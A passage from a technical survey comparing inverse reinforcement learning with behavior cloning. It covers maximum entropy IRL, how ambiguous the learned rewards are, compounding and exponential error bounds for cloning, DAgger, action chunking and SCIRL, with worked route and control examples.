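$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{w \cdot \phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)},$$

where $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable. The model therefore allows for an expert who makes mistakes, as long as expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

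Learning means finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. There are usually too many trajectories to list, so the program works through the states instead. The version below, from Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also handles actions with random results.

The program starts with a guess at the weights, such as zero for every feature. It then makes a backward pass, from the last step of the task to the first, to calculate how good each action is when the future counts too:

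$$Q_t(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s')$$

$$V_t(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)}$$

Here $Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of an action and $V_t(s)$ the value of a state, with $V_T = 0$ after the last step. The second formula is a soft maximum. It gives nearly the value of the best action when one is clearly best, and somewhat more when several are good. These values determine a policy, $\pi_t(a \mid s) = e^{Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)}$, which takes better actions more often.

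Next comes a forward pass, which calculates how often this policy would visit each state. If $D_t(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$, then

$$D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s,a),$$

starting from the known starting probabilities $D_0$. Multiplying the visits by the action probabilities and the features, and adding up over time with the discount, gives the learner's feature expectations $\mu(w)$.

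The last step is to correct the weights. The gradient, the direction in which the demonstrations become more probable fastest, is the expert's features minus the learner's:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(\mu_E - \mu(w)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. If the expert drives on highways more than the learner does, the weight on highways goes up. The program then repeats both passes with the new weights. When the gradient reaches zero, the features match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies here as well.

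The original 2008 algorithm treats random results differently. Suppose an action has no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 4. Ignoring the discount, its average value is 2. The 2008 version averages the exponentials of the values and takes the logarithm, which gives $\ln\left((e^0 + e^4)/2\right) \approx 3.3$, as if the expert could count on good luck. Ziebart and colleagues offered this as an approximation for problems where chance has little effect on behavior. Gleave and Toyer trace the bias to the entropy of whole trajectories, which includes the randomness of the world. The later version uses causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the expert's choices. The two versions agree when actions have no random effects.

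### Where the dynamics and the features enter

The program first uses the dynamics $p$ when it learns the reward, in both passes. Without $p$, it cannot calculate what the expert gave up by choosing one action over another, or where its own policy would lead. A wrong $p$ can also distort the learned reward. If drivers avoid a bridge because it is often closed, a program that models the bridge as always open will learn a reward that penalizes bridges.

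The program uses the dynamics again when it derives a policy from the finished reward. If the environment is the same as in the demonstrations, this takes no extra computation, because the last backward pass has already produced the policy. If the environment has changed, the program must plan again with the new dynamics. Reusing a reward under new conditions, the main attraction of IRL, therefore requires knowing the dynamics of both environments.

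The same dependence is visible in Ng and Russell's original condition for a reward to fit. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and label the expert's action in every state $a_1$. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $R$ lists the reward of each state. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ gives the value of each state under the expert's policy, so the condition means that no other action leads to better states on average. Everything in the condition except $R$ and the discount $\gamma$ comes from the dynamics. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) even includes the dynamics in its definition of IRL.

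The features enter in one place, the definition of the reward as $w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. The gradient only compares totals of those same features.

### Fitting the two routes

The ten travelers at the junction are a useful test because the calculation fits on one line. Let $c_L$ be the cost of a unit of length and $c_R$ the cost of a unit of roughness, so the weights are $-c_L$ and $-c_R$. The smooth route (length 3, roughness 0) then has a reward of $-3c_L$, and the rough route (length 2, roughness 1) has a reward of $-2c_L - c_R$. Under the maximum entropy model, the probability of taking the smooth route is

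$$\frac{e^{-3c_L}}{e^{-3c_L} + e^{-2c_L - c_R}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c_R - c_L)}}.$$

Eight travelers in ten took it. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives

$$c_R - c_L = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

The log determines only the difference between the two costs. Any pair of costs that differ by 1.39 fits the log equally well, so there are infinitely many solutions.

The learning procedure still ends up at one pair of costs. With both costs at zero, the learner takes each route half the time, for an average length of 2.5 and an average roughness of 0.5. The travelers averaged 2.8 and 0.2. The first update, with a step size of 1, therefore lowers $c_L$ by 0.3 and raises $c_R$ by 0.3, which brings the smooth route's probability to 65%. The updates continue in equal and opposite amounts until $c_L$ is −0.69 and $c_R$ is 0.69. Because $c_L$ is negative, the learned reward implies that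 the travelers prefer longer trips.

That is consistent with the log and makes no difference at this junction, but it would matter if workers resurfaced the rough route, leaving two smooth roads of lengths 2 and 3. The table shows the predictions from three of the rewards that fit the log.

| Cost per unit of length | Cost per unit of roughness | Smooth route, as recorded | Shorter route, after resurfacing |
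|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.39 | 80% | 73% |
| −0.69 | 0.69 | 80% | 33% |

A designer could rule out the last row by requiring costs to be positive, but the prediction could still be anything from 50% to almost 100%. Maximum entropy determines which behavior to predict at the original junction, but it doesn't determine which reward explains that behavior. IRL has also only reproduced the 80% that cloning got there by counting, even though it needed the length and roughness of each road as well.

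Even the figure of 1.39 depends on an assumption about mistakes. If every traveler had the same costs and always took the best route, an 8:2 split would have to mean that the routes were equally good, so $c_R$ would equal $c_L$. Villin and colleagues assume that the learner already knows how consistently the expert picks better actions.

### The ambiguity of rewards

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and it affects IRL in general. Any constant reward, including zero, satisfies their condition above. If one reward satisfies it, so does the same reward multiplied by any positive number.

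More recordings of the same behavior do not solve the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that the reward remains undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behavior. Cloning faces a different kind of uncertainty, which more recordings do reduce. Data from a million travelers at the junction would determine the cloned probability and the difference between the costs almost exactly, but would leave the cost of length as uncertain as before.

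Some of the ambiguity is harmless because, as Gleave and Toyer explain, rescaling the reward or making certain additions to it (potential shaping) never changes which policy is optimal. Other differences do change the optimal policy, but perhaps only in states the expert never visited, which are the states where a designer would want a reward instead of a copied policy.

One response is to add a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the expert's behavior. Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. They also penalized large rewards, which favors giving most states a reward of zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a similar rule, which maximizes the gap between the demonstrators and a policy the designer knows or assumes is much worse. Rules like these eliminate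 the useless constant rewards, but they add no evidence about what the expert wanted. According to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers generally do not agree on which rule to use.

Watching the expert under different conditions adds evidence about the reward. If 73% of travelers took the shorter road after the resurfacing, the penalty for length would have to be about 1 and the penalty for roughness about 2.39. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or from experts who share a reward but discount the future differently, can determine the reward up to a constant. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a reward learned from two experts with sufficiently different dynamics transfers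 to any dynamics, and conditions under which a single expert is enough for small changes in dynamics.

Villin and colleagues use this to decide which demonstrations to collect. Their learner can ask the expert for a demonstration in any of a fixed set of environments. It first cycles through the set to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment where another demonstration would be most informative, as measured by how strongly the expert's behavior would respond to a small change in the reward. At the junction, raising both costs by the same amount would not change anyone's route, so further trips there are uninformative about that change. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

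That makes the ambiguity manageable for a laboratory that can change the friction of a table or the weight of an object. The method helps less when neither the dynamics nor the features are known, because it plans in every environment in the set and takes the list of features as given. Someone with an existing log cannot choose new conditions and must rely on the recorded ones having varied enough.

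### The cost of planning and of choosing features

The program must solve a planning problem each time it corrects the weights. For the town with 100 intersections and a horizon of 50 steps, one pass through the dynamics takes about 2 million multiplications. A thousand corrections with two passes each take about 4 billion, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

The computation required grows quickly, however, because each new variable multiplies the number of states. Ten variables with ten possible values each give 10 billion states, and a full table of the dynamics would be too large to store. Even for their simple highway, Abbeel and Ng had the program plan in a coarser version of the simulator. Fu, Luo and Levine wrote in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that IRL had "proven exceptionally difficult to apply" to large problems with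 unknown dynamics. They and others therefore developed methods that don't need an explicit model.

Choosing the features is a different kind of difficulty, because a bad list can still produce a good fit. Suppose the designer of the route program records only length. Because eight of the ten travelers took the longer route, the model learns a reward weight of +1.39 on length and reproduces the 8:2 split exactly. A planner that used this reward elsewhere would send people on detours.

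Adding more features reduces the risk of leaving something out, but it weakens the argument from succinctness. Abbeel and Ng point out that one feature for every state-action pair is enough to represent any reward. In the town, that would take 400 weights, while the policy has only 300 free numbers. Such a reward would also contain no information about intersections the expert never reached. A reward is short and general only if someone has already found a small set of features that matter everywhere.

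In the early applications, people supplied that knowledge. Ziebart and colleagues described routes by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and a well-known helicopter flight project described by Arora and Doshi used 24 features. These lists of features do not have to be perfect. Abbeel and Ng show that if the features can only approximate the true reward, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the approximation. But on the grid, their program needed fewer demonstrations when they specified which of the 64 blocks had a reward. They left constructing and selecting features automatically as an important open problem.

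## Do copying errors grow with the length of the task?

Since IRL needs a planner, a model and a list of features, cloning seems preferable unless it has a serious weakness of its own. The usual objection is compounding error, the claim that cloning may work for short tasks but that its small mistakes add up to severe failure on long ones.

### The quadratic bound

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) illustrates the problem with a racing game. A person drives some laps, and a program fits a linear rule that predicts the steering from the picture on the screen. The rule predicts well, even on pictures it was not trained on, but a car steered by it soon leaves the road. This happens because of covariate shift. Each steering mistake leads to pictures less like those in the training data, which makes another mistake more likely.

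Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose each of the $T$ steps in a task has a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy. Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's error rate in the expert's states, meaning the probability, averaged over the steps, that it picks a different action from the expert. Then

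$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy.

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the learner can make a mistake. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same states as the expert, so the probability that it ever makes a mistake is at most the sum of the error rates at each step, or $T\epsilon$. The other factor comes from the cost after a mistake. The demonstrations no longer guarantee anything about what the learner will do, so in the worst case every remaining step has a cost of 1, for a total of up to $T$. Multiplying the probability by the total cost gives $T^2\epsilon$.

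With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound allows a loss of $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$, the maximum possible. If the loss grew only in proportion to the length of the task, it would be about $100 \times 0.01 = 1$.

The extreme case can occur when a program always takes the wrong exit at the first step but would choose correctly in each of the other 99 states on the expert's route. Its average error rate over those 100 states is 1%, yet it loses the whole trip. If the mistakes are spread evenly, with a 1% chance at every step and no way back, the expected loss is about 37 steps.

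In most tasks, however, the learner can recover from a mistake. Bagnell recommends thinking of $T$ as an effective horizon, or how long the effects of one mistake can last. A car that can return to the middle of its lane within a second has a short effective horizon even if it drives all day.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) make this precise in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the learner's error rate is $\epsilon$ in the states it visits itself, its extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. With $u = 3$, the loss in the example is at most 3 instead of 100. But cloning only trains for a low error rate in the expert's states, so this better bound doesn't apply to it.

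### Corrections from the expert

Ross and colleagues therefore proposed collecting data in the learner's own states. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Record the expert and clone a first policy.
2. Let the current policy act, and record the states it reaches. The expert can take over for some of the steps, which helps when the early policies are poor.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these states.
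4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and go back to step 2.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies loses at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected in the $N$ rounds. If no policy in the family does well on all those states, $\epsilon_N$ is large and the guarantee of little use.

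Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game, where the track floats in space and the car can fall off. Each round of DAgger added one lap of data. Bagnell reports that the cloned policy fell three or four times per lap. More laps from the human driver did not help because they were nearly all the same. DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds, and never after 15.

In a second test, the policies played Super Mario Bros. on levels about 4,250 units long. Cloned policies often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from some distance away and never showed how to get free. Additional demonstrations did not fix this. DAgger's policies traveled about 3,000 units on average.

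The gain was smaller in a third test, on reading handwritten words one letter at a time. The model could use its previous guess to make the next one, so errors could spread, but the image of each letter contained most of the information. The model read 83.6% of letters correctly with ordinary training and 85.5% with DAgger.

These results are good evidence against cloning from a fixed set of demonstrations, but not for IRL, because DAgger is itself a form of cloning that uses no reward and no model of the dynamics. DAgger does need an expert who can label unfamiliar states on request and an environment where a partly trained policy can act safely, so someone with only a log of past behavior can't use it.

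### The reply: cloning with log loss

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given, but a designer usually starts with a number of demonstrations and wants to know how the loss in performance falls as that number grows. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyze this for log loss, the $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ that cloning usually minimizes, and find that the penalty for long tasks can disappear.

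The reason is easiest to see in a simple case. Suppose the designer has a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, all deterministic, and one of them is the expert's. Consider a candidate that would depart from the expert at some point on a fraction $b$ of trips. The probability that $n$ recorded trips all fail to expose it is $(1-b)^n$, which is at most $e^{-bn}$. Adding this up over all the candidates shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that fits all the demonstrations has

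$$b \le \frac{K}{n}, \qquad \text{where } K = \ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}.$$

Minimizing log loss rules out any candidate that gives a recorded action zero probability, because its loss is infinite. If the total reward of a trip is between 0 and $R$, the remaining policy earns at most $R$ less than the expert on trips where their actions differ, and the same reward on the others. Its expected reward is therefore at most $RK/n$ below the expert's.

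The number of steps does not appear in this formula. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the loss is at most about 1% of $R$, whether a trip has 100 steps or 10,000.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound, because longer demonstrations also give more chances to detect a bad policy. If a candidate policy's mistakes are scattered over many trips, a few demonstrations will reveal them. If they are concentrated in a few trips, they may go undetected, but they also do harm only on those trips. The older analysis assumed mistakes that were as harmful as scattered ones and as hard to detect as concentrated ones.

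Foster and colleagues prove the general result, in which the candidates can also be random. For a deterministic expert the loss is at most $8R\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. For a stochastic expert the main term is $\sigma\sqrt{K/n}$, where $\sigma$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect later rewards and is never more than $R$. The square root is there because the learner now has to estimate probabilities, as with the travelers at the junction, and it takes four times as many observations to halve the uncertainty. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, the worst-case rates are:

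| Expert | Total reward at most $R$ | Reward up to 1 per step, so $R = T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | $RK/n$ | $TK/n$ |
| Stochastic | $R\sqrt{K/n}$ | $T\sqrt{K/n}$ |

None of these depends on the length of the task, $T$, when measured as a share of the largest possible reward. If every step has its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss below a fixed amount grows in proportion to $T$ for a deterministic expert and $T^2$ for a stochastic one. The growth for a stochastic expert falls to roughly $T$ if no single action can change the later reward much.

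The result also limits the guarantees possible for DAgger. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method loses at least an amount proportional to $T/n$, even if it knows the dynamics and can query the expert during training. Interaction with the expert can still help in particular problems, for instance when the expert's first move is complicated but a wrong one is easy to correct. DAgger can then learn the correction instead of the complicated move, which offline cloning has to learn.

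#### The assumptions about the policy class

The log-loss result depends on $K$ staying the same as the task gets longer. That is reasonable if the learner uses one policy for all steps, as nearly all neural network learners do. If it learns a separate policy for every step, $K$ grows in proportion to $T$, and with a reward at every step the quadratic growth returns.

Whether copying errors grow with the length of the task also depends on whether the candidate policies include the expert's own. Foster and colleagues ensured that they did in their experiments by using a trained network as the expert and giving the learner the same kind of network. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, with total reward scaled to stay the same, longer tasks did not noticeably increase the loss. In a third task, which required closing a series of open brackets in the right order, longer tasks did increase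 the loss. They attribute this to the expert's policy, which must be more complicated to close more brackets.

A person's driving is not in any family of policies that a designer is likely to write down. Bagnell considers the assumption "generally far too strict". If the best available policy still errs at a rate $\epsilon_{\text{apx}}$, the guarantee for cloning with a simple count of errors becomes proportional to

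$$RT\left(\frac{K}{n} + \epsilon_{\text{apx}}\right),$$

so the length of the task is back, and no number of demonstrations removes the second term. Foster and colleagues can avoid the factor of $T$ only with a stricter measure of how far the candidates are from the expert.

The racing game fits this pattern. A linear rule on a 25-by-19-pixel picture cannot exactly reproduce a human driver, and training on more laps of human driving did not help. But DAgger found a linear rule that kept the car from ever falling off the track, so at least one linear rule was a good policy.

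### The counter-reply: continuous actions

The argument for log loss counts the trips on which the learner departs from the expert. This works for a choice between two roads, but a learner that predicts a steering angle will essentially never match the expert exactly. It departs on every trip, so $b = 1$ and the bound is trivial. For continuous actions like steering, the learner's performance depends on how far its actions are from the expert's and on whether the dynamics shrink or enlarge the difference.

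Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the difference can grow exponentially. Let $\epsilon_n$ be the size of the error that a good method can achieve in the expert's states with $n$ demonstrations. There are problems in which every method that returns a "simple" policy has an error in use of at least

$$C \min\left\{1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

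for at least one version of the problem. $C$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how sharply curved the learned policy can be. Over 100 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 130, and over 200 steps it is about 17,000, although the second term puts a ceiling on the damage.

A policy is simple in this sense if it uses only the current state, its average action changes smoothly with the state, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. Many cloned policies meet these conditions, including a network trained by least squares.

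The theorem holds even for stable systems. The effect of a disturbance to the state or the actions dies out exponentially fast, both when nobody is controlling the system and when the expert is. The expert is also deterministic and smooth, so it doesn't seem hard to copy.

#### Two systems the data cannot tell apart

The proof is built around a pair of systems, each with its own expert. In both, the state has two parts, a drift $d$ that should stay at zero and a second quantity $v$. The learner controls both through its actions $u_1$ and $u_2$. One choice of numbers that fits the construction is:

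| | Next drift | Next $v$ | Expert's $u_1$ | Expert's $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | $1.4d + 0.6v + u_1$ | $-0.6d + 0.2v + u_2$ | $-1.4d - 0.6v$ | $0.6d$ |
| System B | $-0.9d + 0.6v + u_1$ | $0.2v + u_2$ | $0.9d - 0.6v$ | $0$ |

Both experts remove any drift in one step, but the expert in System A pushes against the drift, while the expert in System B pushes with it.

Suppose that every demonstration starts with no drift. Both experts then choose $u_1 = -0.6v$ and $u_2 = 0$, the drift stays at zero, and $v$ shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step. The demonstrations from the two systems are identical, so a learner cannot tell which system it is in, however many demonstrations it has.

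A simple policy that copies the expert in these states must use $u_1 = ad - 0.6v$ near zero, where $a$ is its response to drift. The demonstrations contain no information about $a$. At each step, the drift is multiplied by $1.4 + a$ in System A and by $a - 0.9$ in System B. The drift shrinks in System A only if $a$ is below $-0.4$ and in System B only if $a$ is above $-0.1$, so no single value works for both. With the best compromise, $a = -0.25$, the drift grows by 15% per step in either system, or more than a thousandfold in 50 steps.

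Both systems settle down by themselves, so the learner would be safe if it did nothing. System A is stable because $v$ counteracts the drift, and the learner makes it unstable by copying the expert's $-0.6v$, which cancels that effect.

The growth has to start from a small drift. The full construction creates this drift by adding a separate set of starting states, where the expert has to cancel a complicated function that the learner can only approximate. The learner's first action there is slightly wrong, which leaves it with some drift. Simchowitz and colleagues then extend the argument from these linear systems to smooth nonlinear ones.

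#### Why the bound also covers offline IRL

The argument holds whether the learner clones the recorded actions or infers a reward from the recordings and plans with it. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the bound therefore applies to any IRL method that does not interact further with the environment. It applies even to a learner that is told the true costs, because the costs are the same in every version of the problem. The goal in both systems is to keep the drift at zero, but a planner also needs to know which way to push.

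This weakens the usual argument that compounding error is a reason to prefer IRL. If both approaches have only the expert's recordings, inferring the reward does not solve the compounding problem. IRL has an advantage if it also has a model of the dynamics or a chance to practice.

Knowing the dynamics removes the obstacle. If the learner knew it was in System A, it could rule out every policy that makes System A unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues note that this restriction avoids the exponential growth, though the computation may be slow. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) makes a similar point about problems with a finite number of states. A learner that knows the transition probabilities can work out how to return to the expert's states after a mistake, even from states that no demonstration includes.

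The theorem is about the worst case, so it is less clear how often real tasks behave like the two systems. Foster and colleagues tested a walking task that also has continuous actions, and the loss did not grow with the horizon. The errors did grow when Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on their own difficult system. During training, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the error in use rose, and choosing actions at random worked better than any of the learned policies. This is an extreme version of what happened with Wang's robot-arm networks, which had different success rates despite almost identical prediction errors.

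The result is worse for systems that are unstable without the expert, such as a pole balanced on a hand. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of such systems in which the error at least doubles with each step until it reaches a ceiling. No kind of policy avoids this growth if the learner has only the expert's recordings and the state has enough dimensions.

### What escapes the exponential bound

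In stable systems, a learner can avoid this problem by using a policy that isn't simple. Suppose the learner responds to drift with $-1.4d$ on odd steps and $+0.9d$ on even steps. In System A, the first response removes the drift. In System B, it makes the drift 2.3 times as large, but the next response removes it. A learner whose policy uses earlier states can do better still, by trying an action and seeing which system it is in. Simchowitz and colleagues offer such policies only as illustrations, because the policies are tailored to the problem. But they may help explain why diffusion policies, whose randomness can vary with the state, did better than plain cloning on the difficult system. Designers usually choose diffusion policies when the expert has several ways of doing a task, but this would be a reason to use them even when the expert has only one.

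#### Action chunking

A more practical remedy is action chunking, which is already common in robot learning. The policy predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out several of them before observing the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this prevents exponential error growth if the system is stable by itself and the chunks are long enough.

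In the two systems, a robot can do better by looking less often because the trouble comes from the learner's reactions to drift. During a chunk it does not react, so the system's own stability can reduce the drift. The length of the chunk matters. In System A, the drift grows to about 1.7 times its original size after three steps, then falls to less than a fifth of its original size after 20, so a chunk of three steps would end when the drift is largest.

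Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. Ke and colleagues relied on the same effect when they suggested that copied target positions pull a robot back toward familiar places. Chunking would be a poor choice for a system that falls over without constant correction.

#### Demonstrations that include mistakes

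Unstable systems need different demonstration data. Zhang and colleagues analyze the simple method of adding random noise to some of the expert's actions during recording, so that the demonstrations show the expert recovering. In the example, a drift of 0.1 would distinguish the systems, because one expert would respond with $-0.14$ and the other with $+0.09$.

This has the same purpose as DAgger, but the designer can record everything in advance instead of returning to the expert. On HalfCheetah, the simulated runner from the earlier tests of DARP, enough noise worked about as well as the methods that return to the expert. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, which wasted some of its data on states that poor early policies reached. Pomerleau's shifted camera images were an early version of the idea, although he calculated the corrections instead of recording them.

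Some experts produce varied data without added noise. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the recorded states are sufficiently spread out in every direction and the expert's control keeps the system stable. An expert who makes small mistakes and always recovers may therefore provide better training data than one who rarely makes any. Someone working from an existing log cannot add noise to it, so the log must already contain enough variation.

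#### Turning continuous actions into discrete ones

Another possible workaround is to divide the actions into bins, such as steering angles in steps of 2 degrees, and treat cloning as a choice among them. Many large robot models already do this so that they can use the same kind of network as language models. Exact matches become possible again, so the log-loss analysis applies again. But the robot then carries out the angle in the middle of the bin instead of the one the expert chose, and more demonstrations don't remove this rounding error.

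Cao and Xie (2026) show in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the effect of rounding errors grows only polynomially with the horizon, not exponentially, if the system is stable under the expert and the binned policy is smooth in a particular sense. The part of the loss due to limited data matches the best possible rate.

The result depends heavily on the smoothness condition, which in its basic form requires the expert to choose the same bin with nearly the same probability in any two neighboring states. A deterministic expert violates this condition at the edges of the bins, where a tiny change of state switches the action, so Cao and Xie also consider a looser version that ignores small differences between actions. They confirm that ordinary smoothness, a limit on how fast the action can change with the state, still lets errors grow exponentially.

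Some recent systems learn their set of discrete actions from the data instead of using evenly spaced bins. Cao and Xie show that a learned set can have a small average rounding error on the demonstrations and still break the smoothness condition, which can lead to large losses. Evenly spaced bins are safer because they limit the rounding error for every action, including ones the expert rarely took. Adding a learned model of the dynamics removes the need for the smoothness condition and makes the rounding term grow more slowly with the horizon.

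### What interaction buys in theory

Practice in the environment can reduce the number of demonstrations a learner needs. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) calculate the reduction in *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions*. Their method, MB-TAIL, estimates the dynamics from practice and looks for a policy that visits each state, and takes each action there, as often as the expert does.

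These results assume a finite set of states $S$ and actions $A$, rewards of up to 1 per step, and a separate policy for every step. To come within $\Delta$ of the expert's total reward, cloning needs a number of demonstrations proportional to $T^2|S|/\Delta$. For MB-TAIL, the number is proportional to $T^{3/2}|S|/\Delta$, which matches the lower bound for this setting, but it also needs about $T^3|S|^2|A|/\Delta^2$ practice runs.

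In the town with 100 intersections and four directions at each, with a horizon of 50 steps and a tolerated loss of 5 out of 50, cloning needs 50,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants and logarithms. MB-TAIL needs only about 7,100 demonstrations, but also 200 million practice runs. That may be a good trade in a fast simulator, but it is impractical with a real car. Learning does not always require so much practice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, reduces exploration by starting the learner in states from the demonstrations.

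The comparison also depends heavily on assuming a separate policy for each step. A traveler with a fixed destination would normally follow the same rule at an intersection at step 3 as at step 30. With one shared rule, the log-loss analysis requires about $T|S|\ln|A|/\Delta$ demonstrations, or roughly 1,400, and no practice. These figures are too rough to rank the methods, but they suggest that knowing something about the form of the expert's policy can help as much as interaction.

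The case for practice is stronger when the learner cannot match the expert everywhere, perhaps because a robot has poorer sensors or fewer joints than the person it is copying. Such a learner will make some mistakes whatever it does, and Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that it must interact with the environment to find out which ones are especially harmful. Comparing a robot car with recordings of a driver might show that the car brakes and signals a little late, but not that only the late braking causes crashes.

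## Learning a reward without a model of the dynamics

IRL uses the dynamics twice, first to learn the reward and then to turn the finished reward into a policy. A robot car with a simulator can find out by practice which of its mistakes cause crashes, but this isn't possible with only a log of expert driving. Researchers have replaced a known model with the expert's own trajectories, logged transitions from other behavior, a model fitted to data, or practice in the environment. Many methods called "model-free" remove the need for a model only while learning the reward, so it helps to check each method for both uses.

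### Rewards from the expert's trajectories alone

Classical IRL plans again after every change to the reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, Klein, Geist and colleagues introduce SCIRL, which replaces this repeated planning with training one classifier.

SCIRL uses feature expectations, but for one first action at a time. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the expected discounted feature totals if the expert starts in state $s$, takes action $a$, and then behaves as usual. If the reward is $\theta \cdot \phi(s)$, the value of that action is

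$$Q(s,a) = \theta \cdot \mu(s,a).$$

A linear classifier has the same form. It scores each action by multiplying inputs by weights, then picks the action with the highest score. If the inputs are $\mu(s,a)$, then weights that make the classifier pick the expert's actions are also the weights of a reward under which those actions have the highest value. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each recorded state $s_i$, add up the discounted features from there to the end of the trajectory, $\hat\mu(s_i,a_i) = \sum_{j \ge i} \gamma^{j-i}\phi(s_j)$.
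2. Estimate the same totals for the actions that the expert did not take in $s_i$.
3. Train the classifier to score the expert's action above the others by a margin.
4. Use the classifier's weights $\theta$ as the reward weights.

Step 2 is the difficult step, because an expert's log doesn't record what happens after other actions. A designer with a simulator could try them all, but with 400 recorded states, five actions and ten runs per action in each state, that would take 20,000 runs. Logged transitions from other behavior can also supply the missing information. Without either, Klein and colleagues suggest assuming that a wrong action wastes one step without reward and that everything then continues as it would have. The totals for every action other than the expert's $a_i$ are then $\gamma\,\hat\mu(s_i,a_i)$.

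Suppose a recorded trip has one minute in town followed by two on the highway, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The discounted totals from the first minute are $0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$ for the highway and 1 for the town. Any other action is assumed to give 1.54 and 0.9. The classifier has to make the difference in score, $0.17\,\theta_{\text{highway}} + 0.1\,\theta_{\text{town}}$, large enough, which it does by rewarding both kinds of road.

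With this shortcut, the recorded actions have no effect on the learned reward. The shortcut treats all alternatives to the expert's action the same, so training only has to make $\theta \cdot \hat\mu(s_i,a_i)$ large, whose total depends only on which states the expert visited. Klein and colleagues tested SCIRL on a simulated highway with one feature for each of its 729 states. The learned reward there can be positive only in states that appear in the demonstrations and is zero in all others.

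Such a reward can still be useful. A planner that maximizes it will steer the car back to familiar states after a mistake, which cloning does not teach. SCIRL also did much better on the highway than the same kind of classifier without feature expectations. But computing a policy from the reward still requires the dynamics, because the planner has to find actions that lead back to those states.

In *Contributions à l’apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, Klein (2013) reports using the exact dynamics to get policies from SCIRL's rewards on the highway problem. For a second problem, in which a car must get out of a valley, he used 1,000 random runs of five steps each, 10 to 100 times as much data as the expert provided. Klein also began work on Atari games and on a robot arm controlled by brain signals. In both cases, he found that the difficulty was in optimizing the reward, not learning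 it. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) ask when IRL is worth using, given that its user must still solve a planning problem to obtain a policy.

SCIRL does come with a guarantee. Averaged over the states the expert visits, the amount by which the expert falls short of optimal under the learned reward is at most

$$\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\left(\epsilon_Q + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_c\right),$$

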